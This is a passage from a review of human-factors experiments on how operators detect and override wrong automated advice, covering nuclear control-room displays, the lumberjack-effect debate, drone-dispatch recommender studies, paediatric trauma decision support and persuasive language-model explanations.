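Experiments like these are few and small, partly because licensed operators are busy running plants. The NRC also uses students and former operators as participants. Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, a report for the NRC, add that crews can handle the same event successfully in many different ways, which makes the crews hard to compare. In some NRC experiments, a member of the research team therefore plays the senior operator to keep every crew on a similar path.

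Having few crews limits what researchers can detect. Suppose a new display halves missed overrides, from 40% to 20%, and each crew faces one event in which the controller is wrong. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 80 crews with the new display and 80 with the old one to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Of the studies of licensed crews described below, one had eight crews per condition and another had five crews in total. Giving each crew many such events would reduce the number of crews needed, but would make the controller seem unrealistically unreliable.

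### Making single devices visible

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, report three full-scope simulator experiments with licensed crews. In two of them, the displays revealed the activity of five kinds of automatic device. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, explain what each kind does:

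- *Interlocks* block certain actions when safety is at stake.
- *Controllers* regulate quantities such as temperature and pressure.
- *Limitations* keep the plant within its set operating values.
- *Protections* do the same for values that are critical to safety.
- *Programs* switch groups of components on or off in a fixed order.

A hidden device of this kind can easily mislead an operator. If a valve won't open, it may be broken, or an interlock may be holding it shut, and the operator should respond differently in each case. At Fukushima, the operators had no working instruments to show that a protective circuit had probably closed the condenser's valves.

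Transparency appeared to improve the crews' performance in both experiments. The systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* reports that component-level transparency also shortened response times.

*Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs* (Britt, Skjerve and colleagues, 2002) describes a similar pair of experiments at Halden, possibly the same pair. Licensed operators dealt with two types of automation malfunction. With some displays, they had to infer what the automation was doing, while others showed this explicitly in graphics and words. The explicit displays had no clear effect in the first experiment, but the results suggested specific changes to the design. In the second experiment, operators and automation together clearly performed better with the explicit displays.

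The automation itself went wrong in these experiments, so they are more relevant to overrides than most of the control-room research. They also suggest that the benefit of transparency depends on the details of the display. However, Britt and colleagues measured how well people and automation performed together, not how many corrective or harmful overrides the operators made.

### An agent that ran the start-up

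In Skraaning and Jamieson's third experiment, the automation took control of the plant and carried out procedures, and the crews followed its work on dedicated displays. The benefit of transparency did not reappear. Skraaning and Jamieson advise designers not to assume that a principle that works for single components also works for agents.

*Visualisering og grensesnitt* (Johnsen, 2011) reproduces slides from a talk in which Jamieson described what was probably this experiment. The agent's job was to take a reactor from a cold start to 50% power. One display showed its current action and its next planned steps, and another showed progress through the start-up procedure. When the agent ran into a problem, it paused and held the plant steady until an operator dealt with the problem and pressed "Continue".

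Overall, the operators performed about as well with the agent as without it, but they were worse at detection with it. The displays increased their trust in the automation. They liked the overview and found it helped them predict what would happen. However, they were unsure what the agent was trying to do when it paused, and they wanted more control over it.

Higher trust combined with poorer detection is a bad sign, because operators will probably let more wrong actions through. But these results don't show that the displays caused the poorer detection, because the agent also did basic monitoring, which may have made the operators less watchful whatever the displays showed.

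Transparency may have helped with components but not with the agent for several reasons. A display of an active interlock explains why a valve won't open, but a display showing that the agent has reached step 14 doesn't show whether the procedure still suits the state of the plant. The agent also stopped when it detected a problem, which left less for the displays to add, and they were least helpful at that moment. The operators' inexperience with automation that ran a whole plant may also have mattered, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a real benefit. The type of automation, the task and the displays all changed together, so the comparison can't separate these explanations.

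Research on agents outside nuclear power is also inconclusive. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed tests of the most prominent model for making agents transparent, most of which used automated decision aids for military tasks. Showing more information improved performance in some tests but not others, and any gains in awareness were small. Designers had also interpreted the model differently across displays, so the studies were not all testing the same thing.

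*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, a report on an experiment with uncrewed vehicles, summarizes studies with experts more optimistically and counts Skraaning and Jamieson's among the supporting evidence. It is fair to count their two component experiments as support, but not the third.

### Do higher degrees of automation fail harder?

Skraaning and Jamieson have also challenged a well-known prediction about the effects of more automation. In 2014 Onnasch, Wickens and two co-authors combined the results of 18 studies and found that more automation improved performance and reduced workload while it worked, but left people less aware of the situation and less able to cope when it failed. They call this the *lumberjack effect*, because taller trees fall harder.

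Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the lumberjack effect in a full-scope simulator. Licensed crews tested a reactor's pressure-relief system, either manually or with a computerised procedure system at one of three degrees of automation. During the task a valve failed to close, as one did at Three Mile Island. Crews with more automation handled the fault no worse than the others, and their measured awareness was higher. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model had little to offer designers of complex systems.

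Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied with several objections:

- The valve failed, but the procedure system didn't. The lumberjack effect concerns people whose automation has stopped working or given them a wrong step. Working automation might well help a crew deal with a broken valve.
- The awareness test asked operators how important various measurements were, not what their current values were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether it is open.
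- The operators themselves reported more of the difficulties that come from being out of the loop when the automation was higher.
- With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference.
- The experiment didn't measure performance in routine conditions, so it couldn't test the supposed trade-off between routine and failure.

The objection about the valve rules out using this experiment as evidence about overrides, because the procedure system was never wrong and the crews had no reason to override it. The evidence for the rise in awareness is also weaker than it appears, because the overall difference among the four conditions was only borderline significant ($p = 0.05$).

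Jamieson and Skraaning make a stronger case when they criticise the original evidence. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 studies used anyone other than students. One of those four tested air traffic controllers and found that the degree of automation had no effect on any of the measures. So laboratory tasks support the lumberjack effect, but neither side has shown what happens when a professional crew's highly automated equipment fails. Wickens and colleagues also call the question open.

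Part of the difficulty is deciding how automated a realistic task is. In their 2018 presentation, Jamieson and Skraaning describe trying to check experts' classifications of six nuclear scenarios by counting how many automatic devices were active, for how long, and how often people took over from them. They could justify almost any ranking by changing the formula. Similarly, some airlines wrote policies around fixed levels of automation, then found that pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in ways that can't be ranked from least to most automated.

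The same presentation describes a search for operators who had lost track of what an automatic start-up agent was doing. An expert watched the crews and pressed a button whenever they seemed to be out of the loop. Using the button presses, performance scores, recordings and interviews, the researchers found 17 probable out-of-the-loop cases and 127 in which the operators were in the loop. Experts then examined the 17 cases, and Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that they did not show the expected decline in performance. This is hard to reconcile with the poorer detection reported in Jamieson's 2011 talk, which seems to concern the same experiment.

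Newer experiments at Halden come closer to the test Wickens and colleagues wanted. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) describes testing operators one at a time on a simulated small modular reactor. In one example scenario, the automation keeps working toward its control goals without detecting that part of the plant has failed, and hides the failure from the operator. The researchers want to learn how such failures affect operators and what helps them cope. Testing operators alone makes the experiments easier to run, but leaves out the colleagues who might catch a mistake.

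### Five crews whose procedures did not fit

Paper procedures can influence people much as an automated adviser does. In *Biased Decision Making in Realistic Extra-Procedural Nuclear Control Room Scenarios*, Andersen, Kozin and Maier (2018) re-examined recordings of five licensed crews at HAMMLAB facing two emergencies that their procedures didn't fully cover.

In one emergency, a small leak began in one steam generator after 12 minutes, and a much larger one began in another after 20. The crews needed to isolate both generators to keep them from releasing radioactive steam through the relief valves. But radiation from the large leak could have explained the readings near the small one, and the pressure in the generator with the small leak stayed steady for long periods.

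Only two crews established that both generators were leaking. One kept asking for evidence about the second generator and spoke of the "ruptured steam generator or generators". It scored 4.7 out of 5, the highest mark. The other learned of the second leak when a field operator, played by the researchers, phoned to report it. Two more crews sent someone to take samples but never asked for the results. In the remaining crew, two members repeatedly suggested testing the second generator, but their supervisor didn't believe it was leaking.

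Some crews first attributed the readings at the generator with the large leak to radiation from elsewhere, then decided that this explained the readings at the other generator instead. They changed their minds about which generator was leaking but still believed that only one was.

The other emergency involved leaks that the crews couldn't isolate. The procedures did not tell them to look for the leaks, and two crews didn't look. The crew with the best score, 4.0, questioned field operators throughout. The crew that had done best with the steam generators also searched, but it scored 2.5 because it made mistakes while cooling the reactor and trying to isolate a leak.

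Andersen and colleagues suspect that the symptom-based procedures discouraged diagnosis. The procedures let crews put off identifying the accident, and these crews seem to have taken this as a reason to stop trying to identify it. Crews with a shift technical adviser, the role created after Three Mile Island, did no better than crews without one.

The link between searching and higher scores partly reflects how the crews were marked. In the second emergency, two of the three marks were for identifying leaks. On the third, for cooling the reactor, a crew that didn't search scored as well as the best crew, which did search. The simulated plant also differed from the crews' own, and a single expert awarded the marks. The recordings are better evidence of how crews come to neglect a second explanation than of how often they do.

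A computerised procedure could show the relevant readings next to each step. Hall (2023) compared three types of computerised procedure and found some performance benefits when the procedure included indicators but not controls.

### Asking for consent or waiting for a veto

Some computerised procedures also carry out the steps. Under *management by consent*, the system acts only when the operator approves. Under *management by exception*, it acts, like a Patriot battery in automatic mode, unless the operator intervenes. Watkins and colleagues compared the two in simulated reactor emergencies.

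*Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant* (2025) gives figures for what seems to be one of these experiments, in which students worked alone.

| Average | By consent | By exception |
|---|---|---|
| Time pressure felt, out of 100 | 19.1 | 28.1 |
| Overall workload, out of 100 | 22.2 | 25.4 |
| Time to respond to a second task | 12.5 seconds | 10.1 seconds |
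| Accuracy on the second task | 59% | 65% |

Only the differences in time pressure and response time were statistically significant. Letting the system proceed by default freed some attention for other work but made people feel more hurried, perhaps because the system set the pace. Watkins and colleagues found no significant overall difference in trust. These figures measure workload and speed, so they don't show which arrangement led people to stop more wrong actions.

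### An AI recommender in a chemical plant

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues tested 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, on a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 possible alarms (*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, 2024). After an hour of training, each participant faced three equipment failures.

| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI recommender |
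|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not ranked | on paper | no |
| 2 | ranked by urgency | on paper | no |
| 3 | ranked by urgency | on screen | no |
| 4 | ranked by urgency | on screen | yes |

People in Group 1, whose alarms weren't ranked, reacted more slowly than the others, acknowledged more alarms than they needed to, and sometimes began with the wrong procedure because they couldn't tell which alarm mattered most.

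The recommender combined a model built from expert knowledge with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. Many people in Group 4 ignored it and used the ordinary on-screen procedures. Some turned to it only when they saw they had no time for a full procedure. Others tried to follow both, thought the two conflicted, and gave up on the recommender. Several didn't notice its suggestions at first.

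Even a simple display fault could cause an unintended intervention. One participant tried to close a window but pressed the emergency shutdown button because both buttons were blue.

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, compared 47 people, some with the recommender and some without, on the same kind of simulated plant. The recommender improved performance and reduced workload. The paper is inconsistent about awareness. Its abstract reports an increase, while its introduction warns of a possible decrease and of overreliance. In an earlier study that the paper cites, 32 graduate students had to identify the right procedures for abnormal events in a nuclear plant, and a decision aid cut both their errors and their decision time by 25%.

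Abbas and colleagues also trained a model that used plant data and a participant's actions to predict, with 95.8% accuracy, whether that person would control the upset. They suggest that such a system could offer to take over when it predicts that the operator will fail. But accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether the system should make that offer. If 95% of participants succeeded, a program that always predicted success would be right 95% of the time and would never identify anyone who needed help.

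Amazu and colleagues designed three failures in the plant's equipment but no errors by the recommender. The experiment could therefore show whether people used good advice, but not whether they would have rejected bad advice, so researchers couldn't calculate sensitivity or response bias.

One scenario began with the failure of a pressure indicator and controller on the methanol tank. With a small change, the researchers could have tested whether people would refuse wrong advice. The recommender would have relied on a false reading from that instrument while a second gauge showed the true pressure, and the researchers could have counted how many people checked the gauge and rejected the recommendation.

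## Reasons or confidence ratings: dispatch experiments with a time limit

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have run a series of experiments with an automated adviser that, unlike the recommender in the simulated chemical plant, is designed to give some wrong advice. In several experiments, participants had 30 seconds or less to accept or reject the advice. When the display showed the reasons for it, they usually accepted correct advice more often but did not reject wrong advice more often. Showing a confidence rating made little difference overall.

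### Choosing which vehicle to send

In each mission, a participant sends one of two uncrewed vehicles to search an area. Each vehicle has scores for how long it will take to arrive, how easily others could spot it, and how much fuel it will use. Lower is better on all three. Percentages show how much each score matters. If they are 80, 10 and 10, the participant only needs to look at one score, but if they are 45, 45 and 10, at least two matter. Symbols on a map mark conditions such as rain, which change the scores only if they lie on a vehicle's path.

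A program called the Recommender calculates which vehicle is better and labels it Plan A. The participant accepts Plan A or chooses the other vehicle, Plan B. When the Recommender picks the wrong vehicle, it has left out a condition or miscalculated its effect, perhaps by adding 10 minutes to a journey for a storm that should add 14. The map always shows the information needed to catch the mistake.

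| What the display shows | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| How much each score matters | yes | yes |
| Which vehicle the Recommender rates better on each score | no | yes |
| Which conditions it has counted | no | yes, as symbols above bar graphs |
| How much it added or subtracted, and the result | no | yes |

The high-transparency display shows a missing symbol if the Recommender overlooked a condition and a wrong number if it miscalculated one. Some of these mistakes leave Plan A correct, so participants can't simply reject the advice whenever they spot an error.

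These displays loosely follow the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014. Level 1 covers a system's goals and intentions, level 2 its reasoning, and level 3 the outcomes it predicts. The low-transparency display corresponds roughly to level 1 and the high-transparency display to all three.

SAT is a convenient checklist, but there is little evidence that its levels are the right ones. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed its mixed results and judged it "premature" to call the model validated, partly because even the laboratory that developed it applied its levels inconsistently. The dispatch experiments also seem to apply them inconsistently, with the list of conditions behind a score counted as level 2 in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* and as level 3 in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact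 of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023). The results are therefore better evidence about these displays than about the model.

### What the reasons changed

Tatasciore (2024) had 131 students complete 200 missions each, half with each display, with up to 25 seconds per mission. The Recommender was right 75% of the time. About half the students also saw confidence labels. The results for the 64 who didn't were:

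| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity, $d'$ | 1.62 | 1.95 |
| Response bias, $c$ | −0.23 | −0.36 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

The values of $d'$ and $c$ here come from the average rates. With low transparency, for example, students accepted 28% of the wrong advice, so

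$$d' = z(0.85)-z(0.28) \approx 1.04+0.58 = 1.62$$

The published values of $d'$ are somewhat higher, at 1.79 and 2.18, because Tatasciore calculated each student's sensitivity before averaging.

In 100 missions, harmful overrides fell from about 11 to 7, while missed overrides stayed at about 7. These students' $c$ fell because they accepted more of the right advice. They accepted no more wrong advice than before, so the drop doesn't show growing credulity. For an operator mainly worried about missed overrides, this display would have been harmless but not much help.

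The Recommender didn't help much without reasons. In practice missions before it was introduced, these students chose the right vehicle 84% of the time and took about 14 seconds. With the Recommender, they were right about 82% of the time using the low-transparency display and about 86% using the high-transparency display. The comparison is rough because there were only 20 practice missions, but an adviser that is right less often than its users may mainly save them time.

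### Why wrong advice still gets through

The same pattern recurs across the series. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled six experiments. On average, giving people reasons increased their sensitivity, sped up their correct decisions and made them more likely to accept right advice, but didn't make them more likely to reject wrong advice.

In one of the six, students accepted 88% of the right advice with low transparency and 92% with high, and $c$ fell from −0.30 to −0.48, with no significant change in sensitivity. They accepted roughly 28% of the wrong advice with low transparency and 33% with high, as estimated from those averages. That difference was small enough to be chance, but if it is real, high transparency made students more likely to accept wrong advice, which is dangerous.

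One likely cause is that people read the reasons without comparing them with the map. A glance at the bars is enough to make correct advice convincing, but the bars still look tidy when the Recommender's calculation has left out a storm, and the only clue may be a missing symbol. The Ohio grid operators had a similar difficulty when their alarms stopped arriving. A display could instead mark every condition on the route that the calculation left out, but a separate program would have to check for them.

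Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) found a worse result with a similar task. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that more transparency in that experiment made people reject wrong advice less often and lowered their sensitivity, so an operator would have been better off with the plainer display. A review by Bhaskara for Australia's defence research organisation also found that the highest level of transparency wasn't always the best.

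Other studies are more encouraging. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes research in which transparency helped operators both accept right proposals and reject wrong ones. The side effect is therefore common but not inevitable, and designers need to test each display with both right and wrong advice.

Reasons may also explain something people don't need help with. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, people looked for a hostile ship and identified what it was doing. The time they took showed that they had processed the explanations, but the explanations didn't make them more accurate. Those who found the right ship also identified its behaviour correctly 93% of the time, so explaining the behaviour could add little.

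### The same information without a recommendation

A designer could leave out the recommendation and show only the analysis. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* with 142 students, who had up to a minute per mission. Each student worked both with and without recommendations, which were right 82.5% of the time. Some students saw no extra information, some saw the system's final scores, and others also saw how it had calculated them.

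Students chose the right vehicle 89% of the time with recommendations and 85% without. Extra information improved their choices only when they also had a recommendation. Without a recommendation, they were slightly better at judging whether the information was accurate (94% against 93%), which suggests they examined it a little more carefully, but this didn't lead to better choices.

The amount of detail had a larger effect on speed. Students who saw only the final scores took 19.9 seconds to make a correct decision, compared with 15.7 for those who also saw the calculation and 14.2 for those with no extra information. A bare score is slow to check because the student has to redo the arithmetic. A display that shows an intermediate result to someone in a hurry should also show the few numbers that produced it.

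### Twelve seconds instead of twenty-five

Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision. With 12 seconds, participants used the automation's advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. High transparency improved accuracy but didn't reduce the harm done by time pressure.

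In the 2024 experiment, students allowed 25 seconds typically needed 11 or 12 to reach a correct decision. A 12-second limit therefore leaves many people no time for a second look. Reasons can still help in those 12 seconds, but operators in an emergency can spend only part of that time reading, so a designer shouldn't count on reasons to make up for the shorter limit.

### Labels for confidence

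The other 67 students in the 2024 experiment saw a confidence label on each recommendation. Advice labeled "highly confident" was right 90% of the time, and advice labeled "somewhat confident" was right 60% of the time. The students knew these figures.

| | Somewhat confident | Highly confident |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 74% | 64% |
| Published $d'$ | 1.87 | 1.80 |
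| Published $c$ | −0.23 | −0.53 |

The students clearly used the labels. When the label showed low confidence, they rejected more wrong advice, but also more right advice, and they took longer. Their sensitivity hardly changed, and overall they did no better than students without labels. The labels had much the same effect with either display, so low confidence did not lead students to make better use of the reasons.

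The labels could reduce errors only slightly. Even "somewhat confident" advice had only a 40% chance of being wrong, and when both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the threshold for overriding is 50%. Neither label therefore justified an override without other evidence, although the labels could occasionally change a close decision. With a $d'$ of 1.9, signal detection theory predicts about 12 errors per 100 missions for someone who uses the labels perfectly, against about 14 for someone who makes the best possible use of unlabelled advice.

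McGuirl and Sarter, in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, got a better result with pilots. Their system helped pilots detect and handle ice building up in flight. Pilots who saw a graph of the system's changing confidence were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. But the system's advice was right 89% of the time when confidence was high and only 25% of the time when it was low. Some pilots rejected all the low-confidence advice, which was usually the right choice but meant they also rejected the quarter that was correct.

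A confidence display is therefore most useful when one of its levels would change what the operator should do. If a missed override is nine times as bad as a harmful one, the operator should override when the controller's chance of error is above 10%, so a 40% chance would be more than enough.

The confidence labels also have to be accurate. In the 2024 experiment they were, because the researchers assigned them to match the intended error rates. A real system that fails to account for a storm in its advice may also leave the storm out of its confidence calculation, and so give a high confidence rating to advice the operator should reject.

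Putting a number on confidence doesn't necessarily help either. Bartlett and McCarley had people judge whether an image contained more blue or orange dots, with help from an aid. The aid showed its certainty as a rating, as odds such as 39 to 1, or as a percentage, and none of these improved how well people used it.

### Alarms with more than two levels

A graded alarm, also called a *likelihood alarm*, applies the same idea to warnings. A binary alarm is either on or off, while a graded one might distinguish "potentially too high" from "too high". Suppose a binary alarm sounds 585 times, 90 of them for real faults. A graded version might put 60 of the real faults and 60 false alarms in its top level. A top-level alarm would then have a 50% chance of signaling a real fault, and a lower-level alarm about a 6% chance.

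Evidence for graded alarms is mixed. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, cite research in which three-level systems helped people decide more accurately. But *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, which tested student pilots flying while watching for other aircraft, found no benefit from three alert levels over two. In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey let people check alarms against further information and found that graded alarms had no advantage over binary ones when checking was more costly.

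The studies that found a benefit from graded alarms generally had people do two tasks at once, whereas the dispatch students had only one. Someone with too much to do may benefit more from knowing which warning to look at. This fits the chemical-plant experiment, where ranking the alarms helped. In a busy control room, grading is probably more useful for deciding what to check first than for deciding whether to override.

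### Letting people choose the detail

If people skim reasons they didn't ask for, they might pay more attention to reasons they choose to see. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in two experiments with a Recommender that was right 80% of the time.

In the first experiment, 73 students looked over each mission for six seconds, rated its difficulty, and then chose a display. They chose high transparency on 39% of missions. In the second, 88 students could press a button at any time to see the extra detail, and did so on 43% of missions. Doing so didn't delay them, yet 21 students never used the button. Neither arrangement made students more accurate than a fixed display.

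Students in the first experiment asked for detail on missions they expected to be difficult, which they rated 5.5 out of 10 for difficulty on average, compared with 3.9 for the rest. But a Recommender that overlooks a condition can be wrong about a mission that looks easy, and a student who goes by expected difficulty won't open the explanation. For decisions made in seconds, the evidence most likely to expose a mistake should already be on the screen.

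The benefit of high transparency also depended on practice. In the second experiment, high transparency made no difference to sensitivity among students who used their assigned display in the first block of 50 missions. By the third block, students with high transparency were better at telling right advice from wrong. An operator who sees an explanation only in rare emergencies may never get enough practice to benefit from it, unless training provides that practice.

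### Rare errors and small stakes

As in most experiments, these advisers were wrong unusually often, and participants typically learned after each mission whether the advice had been right, which should have kept them alert. The 2023 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues shows what may happen as errors become rarer. Its 193 participants worked with a Recommender that gave accurate information and the right plan either 65% or 90% of the time. All participants saw its final scores, and half also saw how it calculated them.

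Seeing the calculation stopped people from rejecting too much of the less reliable Recommender's correct advice, but it didn't stop them from accepting too much of the more reliable one's wrong advice. With it, they rejected 76% of the wrong advice from the less reliable version but only 65% from the more reliable one. A controller that is right 99.9% of the time might get even less scrutiny, and its explanation might go mostly unread when it matters.

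Nobody's safety depended on these missions. Participants could earn a small bonus, up to 30 Australian dollars in the 2024 experiment, and the researchers raised the stakes on some missions by deducting more of it for mistakes. Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) found in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* that larger deductions made people check more and reject more of the wrong advice. Showing reasons made them check less but didn't make them more accurate. When Tatasciore and colleagues also raised the stakes this way, accuracy didn't change, and students were no more likely to ask for the detailed display.

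Most participants were students who had trained for less than an hour. A professional might know which conditions the software tends to overlook and check those first. But a professional would also have other work to do, and would perhaps have seen the software be right for years. The dispatch task also made checking unusually easy, because accurate information was always on the screen and there were only two choices. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no such information, and a clearer explanation of the computer's reasoning would have helped only if it had shown them how weak the evidence was.

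## Recommendations, evidence or persuasive text: trauma teams and language-model explanations

Unlike the students in the dispatch experiments, who had all the relevant facts on the screen from the start, doctors treating a badly injured child have to decide while the facts are still coming in. In an experiment with such doctors, an AI's recommendations were associated with better decisions, although a quarter of the recommendations were wrong. But explanations written by language models tend to make people follow both good and bad advice.

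### Twelve trauma cases

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 clinicians from six hospital systems 12 cases based on real patients at a children's trauma centre. The clinicians had to say whether each patient needed a blood transfusion and whether they needed brain surgery. The researchers picked cases that a statistical model rated as borderline for one of the two treatments.

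A recorded voice described each case in about a minute and a half, much as ambulance crews and examiners report to a team leader. The clinicians could answer at any point until a countdown ran out 30 seconds after the report ended. One clinician had trouble playing the videos, so the analysis covers 34 people and 816 decisions.

| Support | Cases per clinician | Right, if settled during the report | Right, if settled after it |
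|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3 | 56% | 55% |
| Organised evidence | 3 | 55% | 65% |
| Evidence plus recommendation | 6 | 64% | 68% |

The evidence display collected vital signs and injuries as the voice mentioned them, and highlighted those that were abnormal or getting worse. The recommendations appeared only when the report ended. Each clinician's cases came with twelve recommendations, nine right and three wrong. The clinicians knew the system could make mistakes, but not how often.

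When clinicians saw both evidence and recommendations, their odds of making a correct decision were 1.80 times as high as with no AI (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). With evidence alone, the odds were 1.26 times as high, a difference that could be due to chance. The results for the two displays also didn't differ reliably from each other, so the experiment shows that the combination helped, but not that the recommendations were responsible. Neither display made the clinicians slower.

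### Advice that arrives after the decision

In 134 of the 408 decisions with a recommendation, about a third, the clinician had answered and moved on to the next case before the recommendation appeared. In at least three quarters of the others, the clinician had already chosen an answer by then. About half of all first answers came after the ambulance report and the first vital signs but before any examination findings.

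Recommendations that arrived after clinicians had decided seldom changed their answers. Clinicians corrected a wrong answer in 15 of the 66 cases where a correct recommendation contradicted it, and gave up a right answer in 2 of the 31 cases where a wrong recommendation contradicted it. Because the recommendations came late, they left most mistakes uncorrected but also caused few.

These switches explain only part of the improvement. Correcting 15 answers and making two wrong is a net gain of at most 13 in 408 decisions, or three percentage points, while the gap between this display and no AI was around ten points. The recommendations may also have guided clinicians who hadn't yet answered. But clinicians did better even on answers they settled *before* the recommendation appeared, getting 64% right, compared with 55% for the evidence display, which was identical up to that point. Some of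 that gap is an artefact, because the 64% figure leaves out wrong answers that clinicians later corrected, and the rest may be chance. Clinicians' accuracy also didn't detectably depend on whether the recommendation was right ($p = 0.47$), which is odd if the recommendations were driving their decisions.

Mastrianni and colleagues think a conflicting recommendation helped by making people reconsider. One emergency physician said this was useful even when the AI was wrong, because "it forces me to stop and think". Twelve of the 35 clinicians ignored the recommendations, some because they knew nothing about how the system had been trained. Others worried that colleagues or lawyers might hold it against them if they rejected a recommendation that turned out to be right.

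Giving the advice earlier could stop a team from preparing for the wrong treatment, but the advice would rest on less information and be wrong more often. A radiologist's AI can finish its analysis before the radiologist opens the image, but a trauma system receives information about the patient no sooner than the team does.

### Before or after a first answer

*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to the first figure or idea one meets. Where designers can choose when to show an AI's answer, experiments suggest that people with less time will stay closer to whichever answer comes first, the AI's or their own. Mastrianni and colleagues describe two experiments that varied how much time people had. Rastogi and colleagues showed an AI's prediction at the start of each task, and people with more time moved further away from wrong predictions. Cao, Gomez and Huang showed the AI's recommendation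 after people had given their own answer, and people with more time were more likely to accept it.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024) compared the two orders directly. Online volunteers chose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by working through a set of logical rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one, which earned half a point, 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. Half of the 316 people in the main experiment worked with timers on the screen and half without.

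| | Seconds per puzzle | Inferior or wrong advice followed | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With timers** | | | |
| No AI | 44 | | 0.51 |
| Advice first | 41 | 59% | 0.74 |
| Own answer first | 55 | 44% | 0.76 |
| **Without timers** | | | |
| No AI | 86 | | 0.66 |
| Advice first | 76 | 41% | 0.77 |
| Own answer first | 79 | 36% | 0.79 |

The order made no significant difference without timers. With timers, asking people for an answer before showing them the advice added 14 seconds per puzzle and cut the share of bad advice they followed by 15 percentage points. Since 40% of the advice was bad, people accepted about six fewer bad suggestions in every 100 puzzles. Scores were about the same, so the faster order was better for someone who cares only about the average score.

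Fourteen seconds would have been trivial for the grid operators in Ohio, who had about 20 minutes once they recognised the emergency, but it would have taken nearly a quarter of the minute available to the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado.

The extra time also helped some people more than others. Swaroop and colleagues divided the volunteers by how often they followed bad advice. On hard puzzles, the half who followed it more often scored about 70% when they answered before seeing the advice and 55% when they saw it first. The other half did about as well either way, and were faster when they saw the advice first. Volunteers who followed bad advice more readily in the first ten minutes also tended to in the last ten, so a system could learn whom to slow down. However, this analysis was exploratory, and the puzzles were little like an emergency.

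Asking for a first answer is an example of *cognitive forcing*, designing a system so that people must think before they can accept its advice. Other versions delay the advice or show it only on request. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that cognitive forcing reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than explanations did. But Mastrianni and colleagues point out that asking for a first answer or delaying the advice can also make people less willing to accept correct advice, and that people find such systems less useful. Forcing may change how readily people accept any advice (response bias, in signal detection terms) more than how well they distinguish correct advice from wrong advice (sensitivity).

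Making people answer before they see an AI's advice doesn't always help, even when the advice is wrong. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, had 300 people predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Some saw the AI's prediction immediately, while others had to answer first. Those who answered first accepted more of the wrong predictions. Everyone saw the same 15 students, and the AI was wrong about only four, so the result may have depended on those four. It is still a reason to test a forced first answer on the actual task before building it into a control room.

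### Explanations in fluent prose

Language models can now attach a readable argument to any recommendation. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such arguments help. In the study, 320 online participants predicted either whether a school student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time on these tasks. A quarter saw only the prediction, and the rest also saw the model's explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

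The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none, and probably also when the explanation was mildly persuasive. The extreme version had less effect, perhaps because people found it overdone.

Marusich and colleagues looked at right and wrong predictions separately, because more reliance on an AI that is usually right should have improved accuracy. Reliance had risen for both, but wrong predictions accounted for much of the increase. People who saw only a prediction were better at telling when to follow it. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so the result is tentative and needs testing in further experiments.

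Extremely persuasive text also made people slower, even though timing started only after the whole explanation had appeared. An operator would also need time to read it. At a typical 240 words a minute, a 60-word explanation takes 15 seconds to read, about as much time as the forced first answer added in the alien puzzles.

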